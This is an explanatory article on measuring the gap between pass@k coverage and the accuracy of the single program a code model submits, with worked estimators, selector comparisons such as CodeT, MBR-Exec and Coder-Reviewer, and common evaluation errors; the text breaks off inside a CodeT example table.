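# The gap between pass@k and the accuracy of the selected program as code models draw more samples

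## Drawing many programs and submitting one

When a system draws several programs from a code model and submits one, the selection gap is the difference between the share of problems for which at least one drawn program is correct and the share for which the submitted program is correct. Drawing more programs can raise the first rate but never lower it, because a correct program stays in the pool once drawn. The second rate depends on the rule that picks the program to submit, and a larger pool also contains more wrong programs that the rule could pick.

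*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek et al., 2021), which introduced OpenAI's Codex model, plots two curves. The first is an oracle curve, which counts a problem as solved when any sample passes the tests. The second shows the result of submitting the sample with the highest average log-probability per token. The paper includes the second curve because an autocomplete tool should show its user one completion and has no tests for the code the user is about to write.

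### Why one model writes different programs

A language model writes text one token at a time, where a token is a short word or a piece of a longer one. At each step, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and software converts the scores into probabilities and uses them to draw the next token at random. The scores depend on the tokens already written, so a difference in one early draw can lead two runs on the same problem to different algorithms.

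Temperature controls how much the draws vary. The software divides every score by the temperature $T$ before computing probabilities, so a token with score $z$ gets a probability proportional to $e^{z/T}$. If two tokens' scores differ by 1, the higher-scored token is about 2.7 times as likely as the other at a temperature of 1, and about 150 times as likely at 0.2. Low temperatures therefore produce many near-copies of the model's most likely program, while higher ones produce a more varied pool. A varied pool suits pass@k, which requires only one correct program in the pool, so Chen and colleagues advise tuning the temperature separately for each number of samples.

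At temperature 0 the software always takes the most likely token, so repeated runs should in theory be identical, but in practice they often differ. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces this to the load on the server. The number of requests that the machine processes together changes the order in which it adds up numbers, which changes the rounding errors. Some current models don't let the user set the temperature. The 2026 documentation of OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to other companies' models, lists temperature as unsupported for Claude Opus 4.7 and warns that setting it has no effect. Anyone who samples from such a model has to rely on the variety that the provider's settings give, or vary the prompt. Li, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode*, used both temperature and the prompt to vary the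 output of DeepMind's competitive programming system. They set a fairly high temperature, asked for half of the programs in Python and half in C++, and put random topic tags and difficulty ratings into the prompt.

The generator is the model that writes the programs, a candidate is one program it writes for a given problem, and the sample budget, k, is the number of candidates per problem.

### Visible and hidden tests

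Researchers check a candidate program by running it on tests rather than comparing its text with a reference solution, because very different programs can do the same job. Each test consists of an input and its expected output, and a candidate counts as correct if it gives the expected output on every test. HumanEval, the set of 164 hand-written Python problems released with the Codex paper, has an average of 7.7 tests per problem. Competition problems typically have more, roughly 25 to 100 according to *Planning In Natural Language Improves LLM Search For Code Generation* (2024), and contestants see only a small subset of the tests.

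That split between tests a solver may use and tests that determine whether its program is correct predates Codex. In *SPoC*, Kulal, Pasupat and colleagues (2019) built a system that translates line-by-line pseudocode into C++. The system could run its attempts against public tests, but it had to submit one final program, which succeeded only if it passed both the public tests and a set of hidden ones. One problem asks for a program that reads a count, then that many numbers, and prints the numbers in ascending order. A public test supplies 3, 2, 4, 1, 5 and expects 1, 2, 3, 4, 5. A hidden test supplies 9, 2, 4, 5, 6, 2, 7, 1 and expects the sorted list with the 2 printed twice.

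A candidate might put the numbers in a set, a data structure that drops duplicates, before sorting them. It would pass the public test but fail the hidden one. A candidate that ignored the numbers and counted upwards from 1 would also pass the public test. The problem has four more public tests, which might catch either program. An overfit program passes the tests available to the solver but is wrong on other valid inputs.

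Visible tests are the tests that a system may run when it chooses what to submit. They may come with the problem, or a model may write them, in which case the expected outputs can be wrong. Hidden tests are used only to decide whether a program counts as correct. Li and colleagues allow the choice of submissions to depend on information that human competitors have, such as the example tests in the problem statement, but never on the hidden tests. In the test portion of CodeContests, the dataset they released, a problem has on average 1.7 example tests and roughly 200 hidden tests, most of which they generated by altering existing test inputs.

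### Six quantities on five problems

The table below is an invented example in which a generator writes four candidate programs for each of five problems. A "correct" candidate passes all visible and hidden tests, an "overfit" one passes all visible tests but fails at least one hidden test, and a "wrong" one fails at least one visible test. The system submits the first candidate that passes all visible tests, or candidate 1 if none does.

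| Problem | Candidate 1 | Candidate 2 | Candidate 3 | Candidate 4 | Submitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | correct | correct | correct | wrong | 1, correct |
| B | wrong | correct | overfit | correct | 2, correct |
| C | overfit | wrong | correct | wrong | 1, overfit |
| D | correct | wrong | wrong | correct | 1, correct |
| E | wrong | overfit | wrong | wrong | 2, overfit |

Pass@1 is the probability that a single candidate, drawn at random, is correct. Eight of the twenty candidates are correct, so pass@1 is 40%. Some researchers estimate it from only the first candidate for each problem. Two of the five candidates in the first column are correct, which also gives 40%, though on real data the two estimates will usually differ a little by chance.

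Coverage is the share of problems with at least one correct program among the k drawn. Problems A, B, C and D qualify, so coverage is 80%. This measure is usually called pass@k or the oracle, the latter because a selector that had already seen the hidden tests would achieve it.

A selector is any rule that picks one candidate to submit without seeing the hidden tests. In this example, it picks the first candidate that passes the visible tests. Selected accuracy is the share of problems on which the selector's pick is correct. Here the pick is correct on A, B and D, so selected accuracy is 60%. Li and colleagues use a more general measure, n@k, for systems that may submit n of their k candidates. It equals selected accuracy when n is 1 and coverage when n is k.

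The selection gap is coverage minus selected accuracy, which is 20 percentage points in the table. All of it comes from problem C, where a correct program was in third place but the selector chose an overfit one. Problem E adds nothing to the gap because none of its candidates was correct. A system that rewrites its candidates after a failed test might still have solved E, but a selector can only choose from programs already in the pool. *Oracle Gap and Signal Fidelity* (Hu, 2026) therefore treats repair separately from selection.

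Captured share puts the selector's gain in proportion to the room it had:

captured share = (selected accuracy − pass@1) / (coverage − pass@1)

For the table, the share is (60 − 40) / (80 − 40), or 50%. Picking at random gives 0% on average, and perfect picking gives 100%. A selector that does worse than chance has a negative share. If every problem's candidates are either all correct or all wrong, coverage equals pass@1 and the share is undefined, because the choice of candidate can't change the result.

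Papers differ in the terms they use for these quantities. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2026) defines its "generation-verification gap" as the selection gap above. *Rethinking Neural Decompilation* (2026), a study of models that turn compiled programs back into source code, reports the captured share, which is the percentage of the distance between random choice and the oracle that each selector closes. Hu uses "oracle gap" for the distance between the oracle and a reference output, usually the first sample. In the table that distance is 40 points, twice the selection gap. Hu also uses "coverage" for the share of problems on which the selector has any usable evidence, not for pass@k.

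### When coverage is what a user receives

When a system submits only one of the programs it draws, its accuracy can fall below coverage. The two are guaranteed to match only if the system has a test that accepts every correct program and rejects every wrong one. It can then submit the first candidate that passes, and it will be right whenever the pool contains a correct program. If the test accepts some wrong programs, the system may submit one of them instead of a correct one, and if the test rejects some correct programs, the system may have nothing to submit even though the pool contains a solution. A weaker test can still be enough for a particular pool by chance, as in problem D, where every wrong candidate happens to fail the visible tests.

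Formal mathematics comes close to having such a test, because a proof checker can determine whether a proposed proof of a theorem stated in the language Lean is valid. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) put programming in the same group, as a field where answers can be verified automatically and higher coverage therefore translates directly into better performance. That is fair for a developer who already has all the tests that determine whether a program is correct. It is less fair for competition problems, because the tests behind the paper's coverage figures are hidden from the model, and a contestant would have only the few examples in the problem statement. The autocomplete user in the Codex paper has no tests.

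Hidden tests cover a finite list of inputs, and they can accept wrong programs or reject correct ones. Li and colleagues read programs that had passed every test in existing benchmarks and found that some were wrong, so they generated extra tests for their own dataset. Brown and colleagues report that some competition problems allow several valid answers while the tests accept only one, and that some test suites for real software give different results on the same program from one run to the next. "Correct" in a published curve therefore means "passed the hidden tests", and where those tests accept wrong programs, both coverage and selected accuracy can be too high.

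### What more samples might change

Suppose the generator writes a fifth candidate for each problem in the table, and the new ones are correct for A and E and wrong for the rest. Pass@1 is still 40%, now ten out of twenty-five, and coverage reaches 100%. The selector still submits the overfit program for E because it comes first, so selected accuracy stays at 60%. The selection gap has doubled to 40 points, and the captured share has fallen from a half to a third. If candidate 2 for E had failed a visible test, the selector would have submitted the fifth candidate, and the captured share would have risen to two thirds. The captured share can therefore rise or fall as k grows, so measurements are needed to tell whether it shrinks in practice.

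The answer could also depend on the generator. A larger model tends to produce more correct candidates per pool, which should make it easier to select one. But its pass@1 is also higher, which leaves less room between pass@1 and coverage, so a gap between selected accuracy and coverage that is small in percentage points may still be most of that room. Does a larger generator help selection keep up with coverage, or does it only raise both?

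Visible tests can also be too weak to separate correct programs from wrong ones. In one problem that Li and colleagues print, a program must decide whether a typist can turn one string into another by pressing Backspace in place of some of the keys. The example test has four cases, with the answers yes, no, no and yes, so a program that guessed at random would pass it one time in sixteen. Among four such programs, a pass is unlikely. Among 1,600, about a hundred would pass, and a selector using only this test could not tell them from a correct program. Real candidates do better than random guessing, and their mistakes are less random, so this calculation does not show whether weak visible tests push selection towards overfit programs as the pool grows.

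## Measuring coverage and selected accuracy from one pool

An evaluator can compute coverage and selected accuracy for every sample budget up to n from a single pool of n candidates per problem. The evaluator runs the hidden tests on all n candidates and labels each one correct or incorrect. The selector then scores all n without access to those labels, and the evaluator calculates both metrics at each budget from the labels and scores.

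A more obvious method is to draw k fresh candidates for each budget, run the selector once and check whether it picks a correct program. This gives the right answer on average, but *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) points out that it wastes samples, because candidates drawn for one budget are not reused for the others. It is also noisy. If a random set of k candidates has probability q of containing a correct one, checking a single set gives 1 or 0, with variance q(1 − q). *Top Pass* (Lyu, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives this formula for pass@k. Averaging over every possible set of k candidates from the pool removes this part of the noise, and two counting formulas give the average without listing the sets.

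### Counting the sets of k candidates

Suppose that c of the n candidates for a problem are correct. The number of different sets of k candidates is $\binom{n}{k}$, read "n choose k", and $\binom{n-c}{k}$ of those sets contain only wrong candidates. The share of sets with at least one correct candidate is therefore

$$\text{coverage at } k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The evaluator averages this estimate over all problems. Chen and colleagues, who used it with n = 200 and k up to 100, prove that it is unbiased, meaning that its average over many pools equals the true probability that k fresh candidates include a correct one. This holds because any k members of a pool of independent draws are also k independent draws.

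Estimating pass@1 as c/n and computing 1 − (1 − c/n)^k underestimates pass@k on average. This amounts to drawing k candidates with replacement, so the same wrong program can turn up twice. With two correct candidates out of ten and k = 5, this estimate is 0.672, while the correct formula gives 0.778. Chen and colleagues found that some of the bias remains even when n is more than five times k.

For selected accuracy, the evaluator sorts the n candidates by the selector's score, with the best at rank 1. The selector submits the candidate at rank r when the set contains that candidate and none of the r − 1 above it. The other k − 1 members must then come from the n − r candidates below, which leaves $\binom{n-r}{k-1}$ possible sets. Adding up over the correct candidates gives

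$$\text{selected accuracy at } k = \sum_{r \,:\, \text{correct}} \frac{\binom{n-r}{k-1}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

This estimator comes from work on reward models, which are trained to predict how much people will like an answer. *WebGPT* (2021), OpenAI's paper on a question-answering system that browses the web, derives it for the case where a reward model picks the best of several answers. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* explains it as considering every possible subset at once. *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (2026) applies the estimator to image generators and notes that it reduces to the pass@k formula when the picker is perfect.

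*Fewer Bits, More Tries* (Galanti, Susskind and Malach, 2026) uses the ranked estimator for code, with pools of 50 candidates per problem. Its main selector submits the candidate with the highest average log-probability per token among those that pass the visible tests, or among the whole set if none passes. This is equivalent to a single ranking with all the passing candidates first, so the formula applies directly.

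The binomial coefficients become very large (200 choose 100 is about 9 × 10^58), so software should not compute them separately and then divide. In the ranked formula, the probability of submitting rank 1 is k/n, and multiplying the probability for rank r by (n − r − k + 1)/(n − r) gives the probability for rank r + 1. *Pass@K Policy Optimization* (2025) gives a similar product for scores that are not just right or wrong.

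Lyu and colleagues also use "pass@k" to mean that at least one of the top k programs in a ranked list of 200 is correct. In this sense, their ranker's pass@1 for ChatGPT's programs on CodeContests was 7.3%, which is the selected accuracy at a budget of 200. ChatGPT's ordinary pass@1, with one program drawn at random, was 2.9%.

### Ten candidates, two of them correct

Take one problem with n = 10, where the correct candidates are at ranks 2 and 7.

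| k | Coverage | Selected accuracy | Selection gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.000 |
| 2 | 0.378 | 0.244 | 0.133 |
| 5 | 0.778 | 0.278 | 0.500 |
| 8 | 0.978 | 0.178 | 0.800 |
| 10 | 1.000 | 0.000 | 1.000 |

At k = 2 there are 45 possible pairs, and 28 contain only wrong candidates, so coverage is 17/45. The selector submits the candidate at rank 2 in the eight pairs where the other candidate ranks lower, and the one at rank 7 in three pairs, so selected accuracy is 11/45. At k = 5 the selector never submits the candidate at rank 7, because that candidate would have to outrank four others and only three rank below it. The selector submits the candidate at rank 2 in 70 of the 252 possible sets, so selected accuracy is 70/252. At k = 10 the set is the whole pool, and the selector submits the candidate at rank 1, which is wrong.

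Selected accuracy rises and then falls because the program at rank 2 is selected only if the set includes it and leaves out the program at rank 1. The probability that the set includes rank 2 is k/10, which grows with k. If it does, the probability that it leaves out rank 1 is (10 − k)/9, which shrinks as k grows. The product of these probabilities peaks at k = 5.

*Whether or Where?* (2026) generalizes this argument. On average, the best-scoring of k candidates sits a fraction k/(k + 1) of the way up the selector's ranking of everything the generator might write, which is 83% for k = 5 and 99% for k = 100. Selected accuracy therefore rises with k as long as higher-ranked programs are more often correct, and it can fall if the programs at the very top are correct less often than those just below. A benchmark's curve averages many problems, some with a correct program at the top of the ranking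 and some without, so it can look much flatter than the curve for any one problem.

### Ties and selectors that compare candidates

Many selectors give several candidates the same score. For example, a selector that only checks whether a program passes the visible tests has only two possible scores. The simplest fair way to handle ties is to break them at random, and *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* notes that replacing each tied candidate's label with the average label of its group has the same effect. *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026) counts the sets directly. If E candidates score no higher than the tied group and L score strictly lower, the group supplies the winner in $\binom{E}{k} - \binom{L}{k}$ sets. The evaluator divides this count by $\binom{n}{k}$ and multiplies the result by the share of the group that is correct.

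Suppose that in the ten-candidate example the top four candidates pass the visible tests, the other six fail, and the selector uses no other information. One passing candidate and one failing candidate are correct. Selected accuracy is then 0.222 at k = 2, 0.248 at k = 5 and 0.250 at k = 10. It levels off at the share of passing candidates that are correct, whereas under the strict ranking it fell to zero.

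Breaking ties by sort order is an easy mistake that can inflate selected accuracy. If each row holds the score followed by the correctness label, an ordinary descending sort puts the correct programs first within every tie. In this example, the selected accuracy at k = 10 would come out as 1 instead of 0.25.

The ranked formula also works only if a candidate's score doesn't depend on the other candidates in the set. This isn't true of selectors based on agreement between programs, such as CodeT, which runs the candidates on model-written tests and favours groups of candidates that pass the same tests. A program in a large group in a pool of 50 may be alone in a set of five. For these selectors, the evaluator has to draw random sets of k from the pool, rerun the selector on each and average the results. *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* uses 4,000 sets for a selector that its formula doesn't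 cover. With that many, the standard error for one problem is at most 0.8 percentage points. With 120 it can reach 4.6 points, though averaging over many problems shrinks it.

### Gap, captured share and ratio

The ratio of selected accuracy to coverage is a third way to summarize selection, besides the selection gap and the captured share. Selection can get worse by one of these measures but not by another. The first two rows of the table below are invented and show one generator at two budgets. The last two come from Galanti and colleagues' results on HumanEval+, a version of HumanEval with extra tests, for two sizes of the open-weight model Qwen2.5-Coder. The last three columns are calculated from the others.

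| | Pass@1 | Selected accuracy | Coverage | Gap (points) | Captured share | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented, k = 10 | 20.0% | 40.0% | 50.0% | 10.0 | 67% | 80% |
| Invented, k = 100 | 20.0% | 55.0% | 70.0% | 15.0 | 70% | 79% |
| 3 billion parameters, k = 50 | 77.4% | 87.9% | 93.9% | 6.0 | 64% | 94% |
| 32 billion parameters, k = 50 | 85.1% | 89.3% | 92.1% | 2.8 | 60% | 97% |

In the invented rows, selection gets worse when judged by the gap or the ratio but better when judged by the captured share. Of the two real models, the larger does better on the first two measures, with less than half the gap and a higher ratio, but slightly worse on the captured share.

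The gap is the accuracy a perfect selector would gain over the current one, so it is the best figure for deciding whether to build a better selector. The captured share is a better measure of the selector itself. The ratio is the hardest to interpret because a high value can come mostly from the generator. Picking at random would give a ratio of 82% for the smaller model and 92% for the larger one.

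The captured share becomes unstable when pass@1 is close to coverage. The larger model has a gap of only 7.0 points between them, or about eleven of HumanEval+'s 164 problems, so one more correct selection would raise its captured share from 60% to 69%, above the smaller model's. The evaluator should calculate the share from benchmark-wide averages, since it is often undefined on a single problem. Publishing pass@1, selected accuracy and coverage together lets readers calculate whichever summary they want.

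Hu's "effective capture" differs from the captured share because it leaves out cases where the selector replaces a correct first candidate with a wrong one. Hu drew 2,888 pools of five candidates each for competition programming problems from LiveCodeBench. In 339 of the pools, the first candidate was wrong but another was correct. A language model from the generator's own family chose a correct program in 199 of these 339, for an effective capture of 59%. But it also replaced a correct first candidate with a wrong one in 98 other pools. Compared with always choosing the first candidate, the net gain was 101 pools, for a captured share of 30%. A selector using public tests chose a correct program in 235 of the 339 pools and never replaced a correct first candidate with a wrong one, so both figures are 69%.

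### Intervals, and budgets close to the pool size

Candidates for the same problem tend to succeed or fail together, so 50 candidates for each of 164 problems are not 8,200 independent observations. Evaluators usually account for this by bootstrapping over problems. They draw 164 problems at random with replacement from the original 164, keep each problem's pool intact, and recompute both curves. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the results gives a 95% confidence interval. Galanti and colleagues use 10,000 repetitions. Hu, who sampled each problem in three separate runs, keeps the runs for a problem together and gets an interval of 7.0 to 9.4 points around the public-test selector's gain of 8.1.

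Each repetition should recompute the quantity being reported. For the selection gap, this means subtracting selected accuracy from coverage within each repetition. Comparing the two curves' separate intervals overstates the uncertainty in the gap, because a hard problem lowers both curves at once. Likewise, a claim that selected accuracy drops from k = 20 to k = 50 needs an interval for the difference between those two points.

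Intervals on small benchmarks are still wide. Galanti and colleagues used visible tests to select one of 50 candidates from a 7-billion-parameter model, then compared the result with a single candidate from the 32-billion-parameter model. The smaller model led by 5.8 points on HumanEval+, with an interval from 1.8 to 10.0.

Estimates also get noisier as k approaches n, because the possible sets of k candidates overlap more, until at k = n there is only one set. Suppose each candidate has a 1 in 50 chance of solving a problem. True coverage at k = 50 is 64%, but the estimate from a pool of 50 can only be 0 or 1, so its standard deviation is 0.48. A pool of 100 reduces that to 0.30. Over 164 such problems, the standard error of the average falls from 3.8 to 2.3 percentage points.

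Selected accuracy depends on even fewer programs. With n = 10 and k = 5, the top three candidates carry 92% of the weight in the formula, and at k = n the top one carries all of it. Swapping the top two candidates in the worked example would change selected accuracy at k = 10 from 0 to 1. Chen and colleagues set n to twice the largest k, which is a reasonable minimum. Galanti and colleagues' figures for k = 50 use the whole pool, so each depends on one submission per problem. A small dip at the end of such a curve is therefore weak evidence of a real decline.

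### Errors and how they show

The most damaging mistake is to grade the submission with the tests that selected it. In the invented five-problem example, grading with the visible tests would put both coverage and selected accuracy at 100%, when the true figures were 80% and 60%. The two measures are then equal at every k, so a gap of exactly zero is a reason to check which tests the selector ran. If a benchmark has no separate visible tests, the evaluator can split its tests. Galanti and colleagues did this for BigCodeBench, whose tasks involve calls to software libraries, by using a fixed part of each task's tests for selection and the rest for grading.

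The same problem affects selectors that use noisy scores, such as ratings from a language model. *Holdout Best-of-N* (Shah and Li, 2026) shows that reusing the selection scores can overstate the winner's expected score, because the winner is often a candidate whose rating happened to come out high. Evaluating the winner with one fresh rating removes this bias. For code, evaluating it on hidden tests does too.

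Selected accuracy can never exceed coverage when both come from the same candidates and the same labels, but Galanti and colleagues report results that violate this limit. For three versions of Qwen3.6-27B, stored at different numerical precision, CodeT with 8 candidates reached 37.2%, 37.1% and 38.1% on LiveCodeBench, while coverage with 50 candidates was 35.4%, 34.3% and 34.3%. They state that this experiment ran its generated tests on the existing pools of 50 and found no mismatched labels, which rules out separately drawn pools as the cause. They offer no other explanation. The programs may have been extracted or graded differently for the two figures, but until the cause is known, neither figure is safe to use for calculating a selection gap.

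The paper's CodeT results for Qwen2.5-Coder on LiveCodeBench, however, come from newly generated candidates, while the coverage figures come from the main pools. Subtracting one from the other mixes the selector's errors with differences between two runs of the generator. Galanti and colleagues found that pass@1 differed by roughly 1.5 to 2.3 points between independent runs of the 7-billion-parameter model, and they leave these LiveCodeBench results out of their paired comparisons.

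A mismatch of this kind usually doesn't produce an impossible value, so a more sensitive check is to compare the curves at k = 1. Both must equal pass@1 exactly there, because the selector has only one candidate. If they differ, the curves were computed from different pools, labels or sets of problems. Giving each candidate an identifier and storing its label, score and test results under that identifier prevents the error.

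Problems can also drop out of the selected-accuracy curve unnoticed. When a model has to write the tests, it sometimes produces none that run, and leaving those problems out would make selection look better than it is. Galanti and colleagues keep them in and submit the program with the highest average log-probability. The number of problems affected can depend on the output format. One version of Qwen3.6-27B produced usable tests for 0.6% of LiveCodeBench problems when asked for a single structured list, and for 97.7% when asked for one test per line. The list format did worse because when a list was cut off at the length limit, none of its tests could be read.

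Faulty code extraction lowers both curves. A model's reply often mixes explanation with several blocks of code, and the evaluator's software must find the program. On BigCodeBench, Galanti and colleagues' fallback method sometimes took the wrong block from Qwen3.6-27B's replies. Proper extraction raised pass@1 from 9.18% to 26.70% on the same generations. The fault also showed in the share of extracted programs that were valid Python, which rose from 72.9% to 93.1% with proper extraction. Extraction errors can also distort the comparison between the curves. If the software damages some candidates at random, pass@1 falls a lot, but coverage at a large k falls little, and a selector that runs tests can discard the damaged programs. The fault then exaggerates the gains from more sampling and better selection.

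Some formatting failures come from the model rather than the evaluator. On LiveCodeBench, only about a quarter of the same model's replies contained the marked code block that the software required, and replies without one never passed. In the full-precision version, 93 of 175 problems had no properly formatted candidate among 50, which limited coverage to 47% regardless of the model's programming ability. Galanti and colleagues count these as failures because a deployed system would also fail on them. That is defensible, but the resulting coverage describes the model together with its prompt and software. Reporting the share of usable replies next to the curves shows how much of a low score comes from format.

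Some hidden tests reject correct programs, and running each problem's reference solution through the grading software catches the worst cases. Galanti and colleagues removed 106 of BigCodeBench's 1,140 tasks because the reference solution failed on their system. If the tests reject every correct program, the problem counts as unsolved on both curves and adds nothing to the gap. If they reject only some, the selector may submit a correct program that the tests reject when the pool contains one they accept, which looks like a selection error. Running the reference solution won't reveal the problems that Brown and colleagues describe, where the tests accept only one of several valid answers. Someone has to find those by reading a sample of the submissions that passed the visible tests and failed the hidden ones.

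## Choosing a selector and knowing what it can see

Selectors differ mainly in the information they use. Some use only the problem statement and the text of the candidates, an approach that *Pragmatic Reasoning improves LLM Code Generation* (2025) calls content-driven. Others run the candidates, which takes longer and requires a sandbox for untrusted code, but usually gives better selections.

### Scoring the text of a program

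The selector in the Codex paper uses probabilities that the model has already computed while writing. If x is the problem statement and y is a program of L tokens, its score is the average log-probability per token:

$$\text{score}(y) = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L}\log p(y_i \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{i-1})$$

Chen and colleagues drew 100 candidates for each HumanEval problem from Codex-S, a version of Codex with extra training on correct standalone functions. Choosing the candidate with the highest mean token log-probability solved 44.5% of the problems, compared with 37.7% for a single candidate and 77.5% for an oracle, so the rule captured 17% of the possible gain. It needs no tests, execution or further model calls, but it works only if the model's provider returns token probabilities.

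Adding up the log-probabilities instead of averaging them favours short programs, because every extra token lowers the total. A 10-token program with a probability of 0.8 per token has a total of −2.2, so it ranks higher than a 60-token program with 0.95 per token, which has a total of −3.1. The longer program ranks higher by average, with −0.05 against −0.22. Chen and colleagues found that choosing by the total can be slightly worse than choosing at random.

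Average log-probability per token is also biased, because it favours repetitive text, which is easy to predict. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2022), in *Coder Reviewer Reranking for Code Generation*, added useless programs to a Codex model's candidates for MBPP, a set of basic Python problems. Total log-probability favoured functions that contained only a return statement, while the average favoured a program that printed the numbers from 1 to 50, one line at a time.

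Their alternative, Coder-Reviewer, also measures how well a program predicts the problem statement. The software places the program before the statement in a second prompt and computes the probability that the same model gives to the statement's words. The score is

$$\log p(y \mid x) + \log p(x \mid y)$$

and a normalized version divides each term by the length of the text it predicts. An empty function gives the model little help in predicting a request for the decimal part of a number, so its second term is low.

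By Bayes' rule, if both probabilities came from one consistent distribution, p(x | y) would equal p(y | x) p(x) / p(y). Since p(x) is the same for every candidate, the selector would rank programs by 2 log p(y | x) − log p(y), which penalizes programs that the model would be likely to write for any problem. This holds only approximately in practice because the two probabilities come from separate prompts. The p(x | y) term can also favour a useless program, as it did with a planted function whose body was just a comment repeating the problem statement. Zhang and colleagues therefore remove comments, and discard trivial and highly repetitive programs, before scoring.

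Across six datasets and eight models, Coder-Reviewer beat likelihood alone by up to 17 points, but its advantage depends heavily on the generator. *Functional Overlap Reranking for Neural Code Generation* (To, Nguyen and Bui, 2023) compared selectors on 100 candidates per HumanEval problem. For Codex002, a later Codex model, Coder-Reviewer reached 66.9%, while a random candidate was correct 37.1% of the time. For the open model StarCoder, it reached only 38.7%, slightly below the 39.6% from greedy decoding, which writes one program at temperature 0. Anyone considering a text-based selector should first compare it with greedy decoding, which needs one sample instead of 100.

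### Running the candidates

If a problem comes with visible tests, a selector can discard the candidates that fail them and choose among the rest by average log-probability, as Galanti and colleagues did. This requires one short run per candidate per test. The tests also add information from outside the generator, because whoever wrote the problem supplied the expected outputs.

A selector can also run candidates on inputs whose correct outputs it doesn't know. Shi, Fried and colleagues (2022), in *Natural Language to Code Translation with Execution*, introduced a rule of this kind called MBR-Exec, short for minimum Bayes risk decoding with execution. It compares every pair of candidates and sets the loss ℓ to 0 if their outputs match on all the inputs and to 1 otherwise. It then submits the candidate with the lowest total loss:

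$$\hat{y} = \arg\min_{y} \sum_{y'} \ell(y, y')$$

This selector effectively chooses from the largest group of programs that behave identically. It breaks ties by choosing the most probable program, and it treats a program that crashes as matching no other. The idea is that correct programs must all give the same answers, while wrong ones can fail in many different ways.

On Spider, a benchmark where the model writes database queries, MBR-Exec reached 63.6% with 25 candidates per question, compared with 48.5% for a single sampled query. Agreement among candidates may not explain the whole gain, because Shi, Fried and colleagues did even better on Spider by discarding the queries that failed to run and taking the most probable of the rest. This method is a useful baseline because it needs neither a vote nor expected outputs.

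AlphaCode applies the same principle to inputs written by a separate model. It groups programs with matching outputs and ranks the groups by size.

*DOCE* (Li, Fernandes and colleagues, 2024) compared most of these selectors on 50 candidates per problem from CodeLlama-7B-Instruct, an open model from Meta. The captured shares in the table are calculated from the selectors' accuracies in that paper.

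| Selector | HumanEval+ | Captured share | LiveCodeBench | Captured share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random candidate | 30.2% | 0% | 13.3% | 0% |
| Average log-probability | 38.7% | 18% | 16.3% | 10% |
| Coder-Reviewer | 40.5% | 22% | 15.9% | 8% |
| MBR-Exec | 49.5% | 42% | 23.7% | 34% |
| Visible tests | 59.7% | 64% | 29.6% | 53% |
| Visible tests, then log-probability | 60.4% | 66% | 32.5% | 62% |
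| Visible tests, then MBR-Exec | 70.1% | 87% | 38.7% | 82% |
| Oracle | 76.2% | 100% | 44.1% | 100% |

Visible tests helped more than any other single source of information. Log-probability was a weak way to break the ties they left. It added 0.7 points on HumanEval+ and 2.9 on LiveCodeBench, but lowered accuracy by 1.1 points on a version of MBPP with extra tests. On its own, it did no better on HumanEval+ than greedy decoding, which scored 39.0%. Agreement was a much better tie-break, leaving accuracy only about 6 points below the oracle on HumanEval+.

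For that last result, MBR-Exec ran on the inputs of the hidden tests, though without their expected outputs. Programs that agree on every hidden input must all pass or all fail the grading, so no group could mix correct programs with overfit ones. A deployed system has to find its own inputs and has no such guarantee. *DOCE* also reports that about 20 inputs were enough for the best result on HumanEval+, and five on MBPP. A system may therefore need few inputs, but they must expose the same mistakes as the hidden ones. The original MBR-Exec experiment on MBPP also relied on the grading tests, but less heavily, because it used the input from only one of the three.

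The choice of selector also affects the best sampling temperature. Shi, Fried and colleagues recommend staying below 0.5, because all the selectors they tried lost accuracy quickly on MBPP and Spider as the temperature approached 1. Li, Fernandes and colleagues, who filtered programs with visible tests, got their best results at 1.6 to 1.8 on basic Python problems and at 1.2 to 1.4 on LiveCodeBench. Their filter removes many of the extra broken programs that high temperatures produce. The two papers used different generators, which may explain part of the difference.

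A vote that requires identical behaviour ignores partial agreement. A program with a bug in one rare case still agrees with the correct program almost everywhere, but MBR-Exec treats the two as complete opposites. SRank, the selector that To and colleagues propose, lets groups support each other. It gives group i the score

$$R_i = \sum_j I_{ij} V_j$$

where I_ij is the share of inputs on which groups i and j give the same output, and V_j measures the strength of group j, for example by its size.

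Suppose group A has four programs and agrees with no other group on any input. Group B has three programs, group C has two, and B and C agree on three inputs out of four. A vote by size picks A. Under SRank, A scores 4, B scores 3 + 0.75 × 2 = 4.5, and C scores 2 + 0.75 × 3 = 4.25, so B wins.

For Codex002 with 100 candidates on HumanEval, ranking groups by size alone gave 59.4%. Partial agreement raised this to 65.8%, and counting the model-written tests that each group passed raised it to 69.7%. To and colleagues' main comparison has no oracle figure, so it shows the improvement over other selectors but not how much more improvement was possible. They also found that pairs of wrong programs most often agreed on fewer than a tenth of the inputs. This supports voting on average, but a selector can still fail on a problem where the generator keeps making the same mistake.

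### CodeT on six candidates and five tests

CodeT is designed for problems without visible tests. As Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2023) describe it in *CODET*, the model writes tests as well as programs, and the software runs every program on every test. Candidates that pass exactly the same tests form a group, whose score is

group score = number of candidates × number of tests passed.

The selector submits a program from the highest-scoring group. Since the model can get an expected output wrong, failing one test doesn't rule a program out.

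For example, a problem might ask whether a given year is a leap year. Years divisible by 4 are leap years, except century years not divisible by 400. The model writes six candidates and five tests. The column headings below show each test's input and expected output. The last test is wrong because 2100 is not a leap year.

| Candidate | Years it accepts | 2024: yes | 2023: no | 1900: no | 2000: yes | 2100: yes |
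|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | all leap years (correct) | pass | pass | pass | pass | fail |
| 2 | all leap years (correct) | pass | pass | pass | pass | fail |
| 3 | all leap years (correct) | pass | pass | pass | pass | fail |
| 4 | every fourth year | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| 5 | every fourth year | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| 6 | every fourth year except centuries | pass | pass | pass | fail | fail |

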